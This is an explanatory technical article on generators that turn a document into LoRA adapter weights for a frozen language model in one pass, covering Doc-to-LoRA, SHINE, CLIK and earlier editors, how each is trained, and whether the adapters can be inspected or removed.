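# Generating adapter weights from a document in one forward pass: how knowledge is injected into a frozen language model, and whether it can be inspected or undone

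## What does it mean to add knowledge to a frozen model?

Knowledge injection means giving a trained language model facts that its training data lacked or covered badly, so that it can answer questions about them. The usual methods either put a document in the prompt each time someone asks about it or train the model further on that document. A newer method uses a second neural network, trained once, that takes a document and outputs a small set of additional weights. With these weights added, the language model can answer questions about the document without having it in the prompt, and the model's own weights stay unchanged. The second network is called a *generator*, its output a *generated adapter*, and the unchanged language model the *base model*.

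An edit of this kind can take less than a second, and it leaves matrices of numbers instead of the readable text of a prompt. This raises the practical questions of whether anyone can later find out what was added and whether they can remove it.

### How a frozen model can change

A language model turns text into lists of numbers (vectors) and multiplies these, layer after layer, by large tables of numbers called weight matrices. Its output is a probability for every possible next token, which is a word or a piece of one. One run through the layers is called a forward pass. Training sets the weights by gradient descent. Each training step runs a forward pass and measures how far the output is from the desired text (the loss). A backward pass then works back through the layers to compute the gradient, which describes how a small change in each weight would change the loss. Every weight is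 then moved slightly in the direction that lowers the loss. By a common rule of thumb, which *Scaling Laws for HyperNetwork-Based Knowledge Injection in Large Language Models* (Dhankhar, Baha and Saparov, 2026) uses for its compute estimates, a forward pass takes 2N arithmetic operations per token for a model with N weights, and a full training step takes 6N.

A model is frozen when nobody applies gradient descent to it any more. Adding knowledge to a frozen model then sounds like a contradiction, since whatever a model has learned sits in its weights. The way out is addition. Hu, Shen and colleagues (2021), in *LoRA*, kept each weight matrix W fixed and trained two thin matrices, B and A, whose product they added to it. LoRA is short for low-rank adaptation, and the pair B and A is an *adapter*. The model runs with

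W′ = W + BA

so that a layer with input x outputs Wx + BAx in place of Wx. "Frozen" describes the numbers in W. The model that runs with W′ may behave quite differently.

Take a matrix of 4,096 by 4,096, which has about 16.8 million entries. Let A have 8 rows of 4,096 numbers, and B 4,096 rows of 8. Each holds 32,768 numbers, so the adapter has 65,536, one 256th of the size of W, yet the product BA is again a 4,096 by 4,096 matrix. In use, A reduces the 4,096 numbers of x to 8, each of them a weighted sum of the entries of x. B then scales its 8 columns by these 8 numbers and adds them up, which gives 4,096 numbers again. The 8 is the *rank*. Whatever values A and B hold, the adapter responds to at most 8 features of the input at this matrix and can push the output along at most 8 directions. An unrestricted change to W would have 4,096 of each. (Implementations also multiply BA by a constant,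 which alters the size of the push and not the number of directions.)

Hu and colleagues found that a rank of one or two could be enough for GPT-3, whose matrices have a full rank of 12,288. But they tested that model on tasks such as summarising conversations and turning questions into database queries. Adapting a model to a type of task is different from storing the contents of a document, so the result doesn't show how much text a low-rank adapter can store. Low-rank adapters do save storage. With rank 4 and adapters on only two kinds of matrix, the file for each new task shrank from 350 GB to 35 MB. A hundred adapted versions of GPT-3 took about 354 GB, instead of the 35 TB needed for full copies.

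In ordinary LoRA, gradient descent finds B and A. Training usually starts with small random values in A and zeros in B, so that BA is zero and the model is initially unchanged (*BaLoRA*, 2026). A generated adapter has the same form, but the generator outputs B and A ready for use, without this training.

### Four ways to supply a document

The simplest way to get answers about a long contract is to put it in the prompt. This changes none of the model's weights. The knowledge is in the text and in the key-value cache, a store of intermediate results for every token so far, and it disappears when the text is removed. For as long as the contract is in use, it takes up memory and processing time, and it has to fit into the context window, the longest input the model can handle. In *Doc-to-LoRA*, Charakorn, Cetin and colleagues (2026) found that Gemma 2, a small model with 2 billion weights, needed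 more than 12 GB of additional memory with a 128,000-token text in its prompt, but less than 50 MB with a generated adapter. Neither method worked well at that length, though. With the text in the prompt, accuracy dropped sharply beyond the model's 8,000-token window, and with the adapter it began to fall after about 40,000 tokens. In tests on real documents the gap was smaller, with around 1 GB for the prompt and less than 100 MB for the adapter.

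Fine-tuning continues gradient descent on the new material. Afterwards the knowledge sits in the weights (or in a LoRA adapter, if the developer trains only that), and answering a question takes no more compute than before. But every document needs its own training run and a set of suitable examples, and the model may overfit to those examples or lose abilities it had (catastrophic forgetting). Training on a text also has a different effect from putting it in the prompt. *A General Language Assistant as a Laboratory for Alignment* (Askell, Bai and colleagues, 2021) shows this with the list of numbers from 1 to 63. With the list in the prompt, a model assigns very high probability to 64 as the next number. A model fine-tuned on the list does not expect 64 straight away, though it will pick up the counting pattern if the sequence continues. Fine-tuning makes texts like the document more probable,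 whereas the person with the contract wants the model to answer as if the contract were in its prompt.

*Context distillation*, which Askell and colleagues introduce in the same paper, aims at exactly this. It trains a model without a text to answer as the same model does with the text in its prompt. With C for the text, p₀ for the original model and pθ for the model in training, the loss is

KL( p₀(X | C) ‖ pθ(X) )

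where KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far apart two probability distributions lie and is zero when they agree. Classical distillation trains one model to imitate another. Here, as Snell, Klein and Zhong (2022), in *Learning by Distilling Context*, point out, teacher and student start with identical weights, and only the difference in their prompts drives the training. They compare it to typing a friend's phone number until the fingers do it from habit.

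The distilled model imitates the prompted one well but incompletely. In one experiment by Snell and colleagues, a model with 11 billion weights scored 43.4 on ten tasks with instructions in the prompt and 9.0 without them. After distillation it scored 34.7 without them, keeping about three quarters of the gain while processing 11.1 times fewer tokens. Askell and colleagues found a smaller loss: people who compared answers preferred the prompted model to the distilled one about 53% of the time. Both teams distilled instructions or examples of good conduct. Distilling a document also requires questions about it. In the version that Charakorn and colleagues tested, a language model writes the questions, the base model answers them with the document in its prompt, and gradient descent fits a rank-8 adapter that reproduces the answers without the document. With 100 questions for each short passage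 from SQuAD, a reading-comprehension test, this took 631 seconds per passage.

Their generator, Doc-to-LoRA, took 0.086 seconds. Like their distillation, it puts the knowledge in a rank-8 adapter on the same set of matrices, and the two methods differ only in how they compute the adapter's weights. Sakana AI's *Instant LLM Updates with Doc-to-LoRA and Text-to-LoRA* proposes training the generator once, so that each new document then needs only a single forward pass. The 0.086 seconds exclude that training, which ran over millions of texts, so anyone with only a handful of documents and no ready-made generator would very probably use less compute by distilling them one at a time.

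### Networks that output weights

A network that outputs the weights of another network is called a *hypernetwork*. *HyperNetworks* (Ha, Dai and Le, 2016) traces the idea to Schmidhuber, who in 1992 proposed "fast weights", context-dependent changes that one network makes to another. The paper's own hypernetworks took inputs other than documents. In one experiment, the input was a vector of 4 numbers representing a layer in a small network that classifies handwritten digits, and the output was that layer's 12,544 weights. The hypernetwork had 4,240 weights. The digit classifier reached 99.24% accuracy, compared with 99.28% for a network trained in the ordinary way. In another design, for networks that process a sequence step by step, the input was the current item and the main network's current state, so the weights varied from step to step.

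Later work uses the term "hypernetwork" more broadly. *A Survey of Weight Space Learning* (2026) defines a hypernetwork as a learned function from a conditioning signal, such as a task description, to the weights of a target network, trained according to how well the target network performs the task. A generator, as the term is used here, is a hypernetwork that takes a text as its conditioning signal and outputs B and A. This is feasible largely because the update has low rank. For the 4,096 by 4,096 matrix above, the generator has to produce 65,536 numbers instead of 16.8 million, and a language model has many such matrices.

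Earlier hypernetworks had already changed facts in language models, by learning to correct single answers. *Fast Model Editing at Scale* (Mitchell, Lin and colleagues, 2021) presents MEND, which takes a question and a new answer as input. For a model whose training data ended under Theresa May, the question might be who the prime minister of the UK is, and the new answer "Boris Johnson". As in fine-tuning, MEND runs the question through the model, computes the loss on the new answer, and runs a backward pass. For each token and each layer, this gives the layer's input u and the gradient δ at its output. Their product δuᵀ, a matrix of rank 1, is that token's contribution to the gradient for the layer's weight matrix W. A small trained network then turns u and δ into altered vectors ũ and δ̃, and MEND subtracts δ̃ũᵀ, times a step size, from W. The network can be small because it works with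 u and δ instead of the full gradient. For a 10,000 × 10,000 matrix, the gradient has 100 million entries, while u and δ together have 20,000.

Mitchell and colleagues train the editor on a loss with two parts. The first is lower when the edited model gives the new answer to a rephrased question, and the second is lower when its output on unrelated inputs doesn't change. They also name three properties that people still test edits for: *reliability* (the edited question gets the new answer), *generality* (its paraphrases also get the new answer) and *locality* (unrelated answers don't change).

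When MEND makes many corrections at once, it adds up the separate updates, and updates for different facts can cancel each other. *Massive Editing for Large Language Models via Meta Learning* (Tan, Zhang and Fu, 2023) presents MALMEN, which keeps the network that transforms gradients but replaces the sum. For each token j, the proposed update Sⱼ would shift the layer's output by dⱼ = Sⱼuⱼ. MALMEN computes the single matrix S that comes closest to producing all of these shifts. The solution to this least-squares problem is S = DUᵀ(UUᵀ + λI)⁻¹, where the vectors uⱼ and dⱼ form the columns of U and D, and λ keeps the inversion stable. Tan and colleagues used this method to edit thousands of facts together. A later editor, RLEdit, handles edits that arrive one after another. Its training loss covers a number of previous edits along with the current one, according to *EMSEdit* (2025).

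All these editors need a target answer and a backward pass through the language model for every batch of edits. A generator that takes text needs neither once it is trained. The outputs of the two methods are more alike than their inputs. MEND's update is a sum of rank-1 matrices, one per token, so one could store the update for a short correction as a LoRA adapter. Findings about MEND and its successors may therefore also hold for generated adapters, but this is an inference, because the procedures differ.

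### Attached or merged, at test time or at training time

An operator can run the model with B and A in two ways. An *attached adapter* stays in its own file, and the software adds its contribution BAx during each forward pass. The stored base weights never change, the operator can swap one adapter for another, and a single batch can serve users with different adapters. With a *merged adapter*, the operator computes W + BA once and saves the result as a new copy of the weights. Hu and colleagues recommend merging where speed matters, since the merged model has the same shape as the original and runs just as fast. They also note that subtracting BA recovers W. Recovering W requires either B and A or an untouched copy of W, because the merged file holds only the sum for each entry and no record of which part came from the adapter.

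Methods also differ in whether the generator was trained on the facts it injects. In *test-time injection*, a trained generator takes a document that was not in its training data and outputs an adapter for it. Doc-to-LoRA works this way. In *train-time injection*, developers train the generator on the facts they want to inject. Dhankhar and colleagues draw this distinction and describe their own work as train-time injection, with the stated aim of producing one fixed adapter for a whole corpus.

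Their experiments are harder to classify. With each question, the generator received a small set of facts, usually four, of which one was relevant to the answer and the others were random. No fact in the test questions appeared in the training set. The paper is inconsistent about whether the generator still receives such facts at evaluation. A correct answer about a fact absent from training can hardly come from what the generator stored during training. It has to come from the facts in the input or from what the base model already contained. These results therefore seem more relevant to test-time injection than their label suggests.

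### What inspecting and reversing can mean

The words "reversing" and "inspecting" cover three separate aims when applied to a generated adapter. "Reversing" can mean running the generator's mapping backwards, from adapter to text, or undoing the edit. "Inspecting" is hardly clearer.

*Document recovery* means reconstructing the text an adapter was made from, given the adapter and the base model. If this works, people could see what the adapter's maker put in, but sharing an adapter made from a private contract could also expose the contract.

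An auditor may care more about how the model's behaviour has changed, including which questions it now answers differently. If the adapter also makes the model insert contract terms into unrelated answers, a tester could notice this without recovering any of the contract's text, but even a perfect copy of the contract would not reveal it.

An operator can restore the original model without understanding what the adapter encodes. If the adapter is attached, the operator stops adding it. If it has been merged, the operator subtracts BA or reloads a saved copy of W. Both methods remove everything the adapter did, so they can't remove a single clause of the contract and keep the rest. Being able to restore the model also doesn't settle whether the result counts as unlearning, which means removing the influence of chosen data so that a model behaves as if it had never had that data.

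## How does a generator turn text into adapter weights?

How the generator computes B and A partly determines how much an adapter reveals about its document and whether anyone can remove part of the document's content from it. Every generator has to turn a document of any length into an adapter whose shape is fixed for a given rank. Even at low rank, an adapter for a whole language model has hundreds of thousands or millions of entries, so a carelessly designed generator can easily become larger than the base model.

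### From task descriptions to documents

Early generators took a sentence or two as input. *Learning to Generate Task-Specific Adapters from Task Description* (2021) presents a hypernetwork that takes a task description and outputs the parameters of small layers added inside the language model, a kind of adapter that predates LoRA. *Text-to-LoRA* (Charakorn, Cetin and colleagues, 2025) does the same for LoRA adapters. According to *SHINE* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2026), Text-to-LoRA condenses its input into a single vector. It then runs one small network many times, producing a piece of the adapter each time, and joins the pieces.

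A single vector may be enough for a task, because a description such as "solve school maths problems" mostly has to bring out an ability that the base model already has. A contract, however, contains names, dates and amounts that the model has never seen. When Charakorn and colleagues gave Text-to-LoRA whole documents, as a comparison for Doc-to-LoRA, it failed to inject their contents. They attribute this to its narrow training data, while Liu and colleagues attribute it to the architecture, and both explanations fit the result. *vSFT* (2026) also separates generators for task adaptation from generators for knowledge injection, but the distinction is not sharp. For example, the generator in *Parametric Skills* (2026) reads descriptions of skills, but its training starts with the procedure that Liu and colleagues developed for documents.

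### Doc-to-LoRA

Doc-to-LoRA keeps a separate vector for every token. The frozen base model first processes the document as it would a prompt, and the generator takes the intermediate results, called activations, from every layer. The version of Gemma 2 that Charakorn and colleagues used has 26 layers, and the activations of one token at one layer are a vector of 2,304 numbers. Let Zₗ₋₁ be the table of activations that enter layer l, with one row per token, so a contract of 5,000 tokens gives 5,000 rows.

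The generator brings this table to a fixed size by cross-attention. It contains r learned vectors q₁ to qᵣ, the *queries*, where r is the rank of the adapter. The queries are the same for every document. For each query, the generator computes a score for every token, converts the scores into weights that add up to 1, and takes a weighted average over the tokens:

uᵢ = Σₙ wᵢₙ V zₙ, with weights wᵢₙ = softmaxₙ( qᵢ · K zₙ )

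Here zₙ is the row of Zₗ₋₁ for token n, K and V are learned matrices, and softmax turns the scores into weights. The result is r vectors, however many tokens the document has. The formula shows the simplest form of the step and leaves out a scaling constant. The actual generator has eight such blocks in sequence, each refining the vectors from the one before.

Learned linear maps, the *output heads*, then turn each vector uᵢ into one row aᵢ of A and one column bᵢ of B. The adapted matrix is

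W′ₗ = Wₗ + αₗ BₗAₗ, where BₗAₗ = b₁a₁ + … + bᵣaᵣ

and αₗ is a learned scaling factor for the layer. Each query thus accounts for one of the r features to which the adapter responds and for the direction in which that feature pushes the output.

Charakorn and colleagues apply these adapters to one matrix per layer. Each layer has an attention part, which moves information between tokens, and a feed-forward part (MLP), which processes each token separately. In Gemma 2, the MLP widens each token's vector from 2,304 to 9,216 numbers, and its last matrix, the down-projection, brings it back to 2,304. The generator outputs a rank-8 adapter for the down-projection in each layer. The output heads expand each uᵢ from 512 numbers to 9,216 for the row of A and 2,304 for the column of B, 11,520 in all. With eight queries and 26 layers, the whole adapter has 26 × 8 × 11,520, or about 2.4 million, entries.

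The generator has 309 million trainable parameters. All layers share the attention blocks, but each layer has its own output heads. Based on the published layer sizes, these heads contain about 153 million of the parameters (26 × 512 × 11,520).

Since the generator works on activations, its input doesn't have to come from the base model, or even from a text. Charakorn and colleagues trained a version that takes activations from Gemma 3, which can process images, and outputs adapters for Gemma 2, which handles only text. The training data contained no images, but when the generator converted Gemma 3's activations for a photograph into an adapter, Gemma 2 chose the right label out of ten in 75% of cases. For text, using activations from Gemma 3 instead of the base model lowered the SQuAD score from 81% to 71% of what the base model reaches with the passage in its prompt.

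### Long documents

A document that exceeds the limit for one run has to go through the generator in pieces. In their main experiments, Charakorn and colleagues cut texts into chunks of up to 8,000 tokens and generate a separate adapter for each chunk. They then stack the A matrices on top of each other and place the B matrices side by side. For K chunks this gives an adapter of rank r·K, and multiplying it out shows what the model computes:

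BA = B⁽¹⁾A⁽¹⁾ + B⁽²⁾A⁽²⁾ + … + B⁽ᴷ⁾A⁽ᴷ⁾

Concatenating the adapters is therefore the same as adding their updates. A text of 32,000 tokens is split into four chunks and produces a rank-32 adapter with 9.6 million entries. The adapter's capacity and size both grow with the length of the document.

The generator processes each chunk separately. If page 1 of a contract defines "the Supplier" and page 40 lists the Supplier's duties, the generator produces the adapter for page 40 without the definition, and the model has to connect the two when it answers. The summed updates may also disturb each other. To counter this, Charakorn and colleagues spent the last fifth of the training steps on texts cut at random, half of them into two to eight chunks. The equation also lets an operator delete one chunk's contribution exactly, without changing the others, if the adapter is attached and the operator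 knows which rows and columns belong to that chunk.

An older generator keeps the rank fixed. Chen, Fang and colleagues (2024), in *Generative Adapter*, also start from the activations that enter each layer, but they use no queries. They multiply each token's activation vector h by itself, which gives a matrix of rank 1, and add up these matrices over all M tokens:

ΔW = P ( h₁h₁ᵀ + … + h_M h_Mᵀ ) Q

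P and Q are learned matrices, each a product of two thinner matrices with an inner width of 1,024. The formula resembles MEND's sum over tokens but uses only activations instead of activations and gradients. More text adds terms to the sum, and the generator only has to store a 1,024 by 1,024 table for each adapted matrix.

Using this sum directly made training unstable, because the layer's output became either huge or close to zero. Chen and colleagues therefore split the sum into directions by singular value decomposition, keep the 128 strongest and set the strength of each to 1. The result is a LoRA adapter of rank 128 however long the text is, so all pages have to share the same 128 directions. In contrast to Doc-to-LoRA, the model reads each new chunk of 1,024 tokens with the adapter from the earlier chunks applied, so a definition on page 1 can influence how it processes page 40.

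For base models with 7 billion weights, this generator has about 500 million parameters. The adapter it outputs has 32 million entries and changes only one matrix per layer, the attention output projection. Liu and colleagues estimate that a generator of this type for all the matrices would be about as large as the base model.

### SHINE

For each layer, Doc-to-LoRA compresses a chunk into eight vectors of 512 numbers and generates the adapter from them. Liu and colleagues designed SHINE without this bottleneck, so at every stage it represents the document with at least as many numbers as the finished adapter has.

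SHINE appends M *memory tokens* to the document. These are learned vectors that don't correspond to any word. Because they come last, they can take in information from the whole text as the base model processes it. At every layer, the generator keeps the M activation vectors at these positions and discards the rest. While processing the document, the base model also uses a rank-128 adapter, the Meta LoRA, which is part of the generator and stays the same for all documents. The model that later answers questions runs without it.

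The saved vectors form a grid with one row per layer of the base model and one column per memory token. For Qwen3-8B, the grid has 36 rows and 148 columns, and each cell holds a vector of 4,096 numbers. The generator adds learned vectors to each cell to mark its row and column, then passes the grid through a small four-layer transformer.

The first and third of these layers apply attention along the columns, so that each memory token exchanges information with its counterparts at all 36 depths. The second and fourth apply it along the rows, among the 148 tokens at one depth. After one column layer and one row layer, information from any cell can reach any other. Full attention over all 5,328 cells would compare about 28 million pairs in each layer, while a column layer compares 0.19 million and a row layer 0.79 million. According to Liu and colleagues, the alternation saves up to 90% of the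 transformer's arithmetic.

In the last step, the numbers in the grid become the adapter weights directly, so the generator needs no output heads. The generator joins the vectors of one row end to end. For the first matrix in the corresponding layer of the base model, with input width I and output width O, it takes the first I × r numbers as one factor of the adapter and the next r × O as the other. It then moves on to the next matrix. Liu and colleagues tried four ways of arranging the numbers inside the two factors, and training converged much faster with two of them.

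This method fixes the number of memory tokens. If D is the sum of the input and output widths of all adapted matrices in a layer, an adapter of rank r has r·D entries per layer. Each memory token supplies H numbers, where H is the width of the model's activation vectors, so

M = ⌈ rD / H ⌉

The brackets mean rounding up. In Qwen3-8B, H is 4,096. SHINE adapts all seven matrices in a layer:

| Matrix | Input width | Output width | Sum |
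|---|---|---|---|
| Attention: query | H | H | 2H |
| Attention: key | H | H/4 | 1.25H |
| Attention: value | H | H/4 | 1.25H |
| Attention: output | H | H | 2H |
| MLP: gate | H | 3H | 4H |
| MLP: up | H | 3H | 4H |
| MLP: down | 3H | H | 4H |
| **Total (D)** | | | **18.5H = 75,776** |

For rank r = 8, this gives M = 8 × 75,776 / 4,096 = 148 memory tokens. Each layer receives 148 × 4,096 = 606,208 numbers, or about 21.8 million across 36 layers. Doubling the rank would double the number of memory tokens. For other models, the division may leave a remainder. In *Encode Once, Answer Many*, Zhong, Wu and colleagues (2026) rebuilt SHINE for the smaller Qwen3-4B with different settings and needed 230.4 memory tokens, so they rounded up to 231 and discarded the 1,536 surplus numbers per layer.

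An adapter of this kind takes up much more space than the text it encodes. SHINE accepts up to 1,150 tokens at a time, a few kilobytes of text, and outputs around 44 MB of weights at 16 bits per number. For long documents, though, the adapter is much smaller than the key-value cache.

For longer documents, Liu and colleagues add a recurrent version, SHINE-R, which generates two adapters from each chunk. One is concatenated with those from the other chunks to form the final adapter, as in Doc-to-LoRA. The other modifies the Meta LoRA, which changes how the model reads the following chunks.

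### CLIK

SHINE turns the document's activations into weights step by step. CLIK, the generator that Zhong and colleagues introduce, instead starts with an empty adapter and fills it in. It divides the B and A matrices for all layers into equal-sized blocks called *weight tokens*. For Qwen3-4B, with rank-16 adapters on the gate, up and down matrices of the MLP, each of the 36 layers has 72 weight tokens. At the start, a weight token encodes only its layer and its place within that layer.

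The generator is a stack of twelve blocks, each with three attention steps. In the first step, weight tokens at the same position in different layers exchange information. In the second, weight tokens within the same layer do so. The third is cross-attention from the weight tokens to the document, and the text enters the generator only here. This step represents each document token as a learned weighted average of its activations from all layers of the base model. After the last block, the generator reassembles the weight tokens into B and A. It has 1.01 billion parameters and jointly outputs 21.2 million numbers per document.

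Zhong and colleagues retrained SHINE and Doc-to-LoRA on the same base model and data as CLIK, with adapters of the same size, and compared the three. They scored answers by F1, which combines precision (how much of the answer matches the reference) with recall (how much of the reference the answer covers). Average F1 over six question-answering datasets was 30.0 for CLIK, 21.2 for SHINE and 13.6 for Doc-to-LoRA. The base model averaged 50.4 with the document in its prompt.

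These figures exaggerate the differences in knowledge. The retrained Doc-to-LoRA averages less than the base model without any document, which averages 16.8, but its recall on SQuAD was 79.1, close to CLIK's 81.7. Its precision was only 20.2, against 39.4 for CLIK, so it usually gave the right answer among many other words. The retraining may have caused this wordiness. Charakorn and colleagues had trained the original on questions with instructions to answer briefly, but Zhong and colleagues left such instructions out of the training data.

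A second test depends less on answer length. Zhong and colleagues wrote pairs of passages that differ in one invented name or date, generated an adapter from each, and asked both adapted models the same question. Models with CLIK's adapters gave the value from their own passage 72.5% of the time, compared with 53.2% for SHINE and 43.2% for Doc-to-LoRA. With the passage in the prompt instead, the figure was 93.8%. The ranking is the same as before, so CLIK's lead seems to be real, but CLIK was also trained for 39,100 GPU-hours, against about 13,000 for each of the others. When they enlarged the other two generators to CLIK's size, Doc-to-LoRA's average F1 hardly changed and SHINE's rose to 25.3.

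CLIK's updates to the gate and up matrices were nearly the same across documents, while those to the down matrix varied, mainly in factor B. CLIK-B, a smaller generator based on this finding, therefore outputs only that factor and uses fixed, learned values for everything else. It needs 1.47 million numbers per document instead of 21.2 million, and still reached an average F1 of 26.4 with about a quarter of the training compute. Someone inspecting such an adapter would learn little about the particular document from most of its entries.

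Zhong and colleagues tried to update an existing adapter by giving the trained generator the adapter from the previous turn of a conversation, along with the new turn. This failed, and F1 on SQuAD fell from 46.3 to 25.2. The generator had never received weights as input during training, and Zhong and colleagues also point to an ambiguity in the weights that any method for reading adapters has to handle. For any invertible r × r matrix R, the pairs (B, A) and (BR, R⁻¹A) have the same product, so they change the model in the same way although their entries differ.

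### Do the layers need to exchange information?

Doc-to-LoRA and Generative Adapter compute each layer's adapter from the activations that enter that layer. At the third of 36 layers, those activations have passed through only two layers, so nothing the base model computes about the text in later layers can affect the adapter there. Liu and colleagues call this "blindness". Gradient descent doesn't have this limitation, because the backward pass starts at the output and the gradient for the third layer depends on all the layers above it. SHINE's column attention restores this connection by letting information flow from deep layers back to shallow ones.

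Because no layer's adapter depends on another's, Doc-to-LoRA can compute the adapters one at a time when memory is short. On one set of long documents, this reduced the additional memory from 11.5 GB to 3.8 GB but increased the time from 0.21 to 0.55 seconds.

Liu and colleagues' experiments only weakly support their objection. They trained a variant of SHINE with row attention alone, so nothing could pass between layers after the model had read the document. It learned more slowly at first but later predicted text about as well as the full version. A variant that used only the last layer's memory vectors, the most fully processed ones, did worse.

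Zhong and colleagues tested CLIK without each of its two kinds of attention between weight tokens, and without both, while keeping the number of parameters nearly constant. Average F1 fell from 30.0 to 27.6 without attention across layers, to 19.8 without attention within layers, and to 11.4 without either. The generator evidently has to coordinate the weights it produces, and coordination within a layer matters much more than coordination across layers.

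This experiment doesn't quite test the objection about blindness. CLIK's cross-attention supplies every weight token with activations from all depths, so even the variant without attention across layers has access to deep-layer information when it generates weights for shallow layers. A more informative experiment by Zhong and colleagues restricted the cross-attention to a single layer. F1 on SQuAD was 14.8 with the last layer and 45.2 with a middle layer, almost as high as the 46.3 for the mixture of all layers. Charakorn and colleagues also used a single layer in their test with very long texts, in which the model had to recall a four-digit number hidden in filler. The generator computed the adapters for all 26 layers from the activations of the sixth, which was enough for texts well beyond the base model's own context window.

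Exchange between layers thus seems to help a little, and the choice of activations matters more than access to the deepest activations. A direct test would be to train Doc-to-LoRA with and without a connection between its layers and compare how well the two versions answer questions about documents.

### What "a single forward pass" covers

The papers on Doc-to-LoRA, SHINE and CLIK all describe generation as a single forward pass. This is correct in that generation involves no training on the individual document, but two networks have to run, because the generator processes activations that the base model produces from the document. Liu and colleagues' diagram of SHINE shows two passes. For a long document, both networks run once per chunk. Doc-to-LoRA can process the chunks in parallel, but Generative Adapter and SHINE-R have to process them in order, because the reading of each chunk depends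 on the ones before it.

Zhong and colleagues found that the base model alone took 182 milliseconds to read a document of 2,048 tokens. Reading it and generating an adapter took 259 milliseconds with SHINE, 282 with Doc-to-LoRA and 427 with CLIK, in the versions they had trained. Generating the adapter with CLIK therefore took longer than reading the document.

The single forward pass does not include training the generator, which took Charakorn and colleagues about five days on eight H200 graphics processors for Gemma 2. The generator works only with the base model it was trained for, so an operator who switches to a new model has to train a new generator and run every document through it again.

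## How is the generator trained, and does it improve with scale?

Training a generator resembles ordinary training, except that gradient descent changes only the generator's weights. In each step, the generator reads a document and outputs an adapter, the frozen base model runs with that adapter on some text, and a loss measures how far its output is from the desired one. The backward pass runs through the base model to the adapter's matrices B and A, and from there into the generator. Developers therefore need to specify the base model's desired output but don't need example adapters to train on.

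Since the base model's weights stay fixed, the backward pass can skip their gradients. Dhankhar and colleagues estimate that this halves the backward pass's computation in the base model, from 4N operations per token to 2N, where N is the number of weights in that model. They also adapt only the upper half of the layers, so the backward pass can stop halfway down. With a base model of 1.5 billion weights and a generator of 636 million, the generator accounts for about three quarters of the arithmetic. This is mainly because it processes about 46 tokens of facts per example, while the base model processes a question of about 15 tokens.

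### Learning from the prompted model

Doc-to-LoRA's loss is the one used in context distillation. Let c be the document, x a question, y an answer, and Δ the adapter that the generator outputs for c. With p₀ for the base model alone and pΔ for the base model with the adapter, the generator minimises

KL( p₀(y | c, x) ‖ pΔ(y | x) )

on average over many documents and questions. A single set of generator weights has to work for all of these documents and, after training, for new ones too.

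Charakorn and colleagues took most of their documents from FineWeb-Edu, a collection of educational web pages, and added passages from four question-answering datasets. A larger model, Gemma 3 with 12 billion weights, wrote the questions in two rounds of five. In the second round it received the questions and answers from the first, so that it would write new, harder questions. They discarded Gemma's answers and had the base model answer each question with the document in its prompt. For every token of the answer, they stored the base model's 16 highest-scoring candidates and used their scores as the training target.

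The size of this dataset is uncertain. The February 2026 preprint gives 3.2 million texts with ten questions for each web page, whereas slides by Charakorn and colleagues for the machine-learning conference ICML give 20 million texts with five questions each. The preprint's total of about 101 million question-answer pairs fits the slides, but its figure of 900 million tokens fits the smaller number of texts, because 20 million texts would average only 45 tokens each.

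To test the choice of loss, Charakorn and colleagues trained a second version of the generator with next-token loss, which uses only the probability of the correct token, instead of the KL divergence. Halfway through training, the KL version reached 82% of the prompted model's score on SQuAD and the next-token version reached 76%. They also tested both versions on a reversed task that neither had been trained for, generating adapters from the questions and putting the passages in the prompt. Recall was 0.385 with KL and 0.235 with next-token loss. Their explanation is that the full distribution also shows which other answers the base model rated as plausible, so each token carries more information.

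### Learning from the text and from reference answers

Liu and colleagues train SHINE in two stages, and in the first there are no questions. The generator turns a text into an adapter, and the base model, given only a fixed command, has to write the text back. In half of the cases the generator receives a shortened text c′, without the last 10 to 30% of the tokens, but the base model still has to produce all of c. The two losses are

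reconstruction: −log pΔ(c | command), with Δ generated from c

completion: −log pΔ′(c | command), with Δ′ generated from c′

Completion is meant to prevent overfitting. The adapter can't contain the missing ending, so the base model has to predict it from the earlier text, as it would in ordinary language modelling. An adapter that stored the text but damaged this ability would have a high loss. This stage made one pass over 6 billion tokens.

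The second stage uses questions x with reference answers a, and the loss is

−log pΔ(a | x)

Liu and colleagues started by training the generator on sets of several questions about the same text, most of them written by a language model, which produced 15 per text. They then moved to datasets with one question per text. The first stage can use any coherent text, so it gives the generator far more to learn from than question-answering datasets could supply.

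Chen and colleagues' Generative Adapter is also trained first on a general corpus and then with this loss, on questions and answers from existing fine-tuning datasets. According to Charakorn and colleagues, it learns the style of these answers as well as their content. In their comparison on SQuAD, its answers were much shorter than Doc-to-LoRA's and less often correct, so it had a higher F1 score but lower recall.

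Text-to-LoRA, which generates adapters from short task descriptions, can be trained in two ways. The first is end-to-end, using the loss on reference answers. In the second, developers fit an adapter to each task by gradient descent, then train the generator to minimize the distance between the weights it generates and the stored ones. Charakorn and colleagues report that Text-to-LoRA can compress hundreds of adapters and generate useful ones for new tasks.

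Imitation would be hard to apply to documents. Distilling one SQuAD passage took 631 seconds, so making target adapters for 3.2 million passages would take one graphics processor about 64 years. A loss that compares the entries of B and A would also penalise differences that don't affect the model's behaviour, because different pairs of B and A can have the same product. The end-to-end losses avoid this because they compare only outputs.

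### What an adapter is rewarded for storing

Suppose a contract says, "The Supplier shall deliver 40 pallets no later than 3 March." SHINE's reconstruction loss counts every token of this sentence, so it penalizes an adapter that makes the model write "by 3 March" instead of "no later than 3 March." With Doc-to-LoRA's loss, the adapter only has to make the model answer questions about the quantity and the date correctly. The adapter is generated before the questions are asked, so it should store whatever people are likely to ask about, and storing the exact wording helps only where an answer quotes it.

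The source of the answers matters too. If the base model misreads the contract and answers "30 pallets", Doc-to-LoRA's loss rewards an adapter that reproduces this mistake. Devine, Ryan and colleagues (2026), in *Internalizer*, object that a weak teacher therefore limits what the adapter can learn. With reference answers, the adapter can outperform the prompted base model, though it may also acquire habits such as answering in two words. Doc-to-LoRA needs no reference answers, so developers can use it in fields without suitable datasets. When Charakorn and colleagues left out the question-answering datasets and trained on web pages alone, results improved slightly on two reading tests, SQuAD and ROPES. On DROP, which requires counting and arithmetic, the score fell from 66% to 57% of the prompted model's score.

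None of these losses penalizes changes to the model's answers to unrelated questions, whereas MEND's loss does. Doc-to-LoRA's training questions are all about the document, so training does not teach the generator to preserve the model's other answers.

SHINE trains the generator first to reproduce a document's wording and then to answer questions about it, dropping the reconstruction loss in the second stage. Adapters from the finished generator may therefore contain less of the wording than those from the first stage, which may make the document harder to recover from them.

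### Do larger generators produce better adapters?

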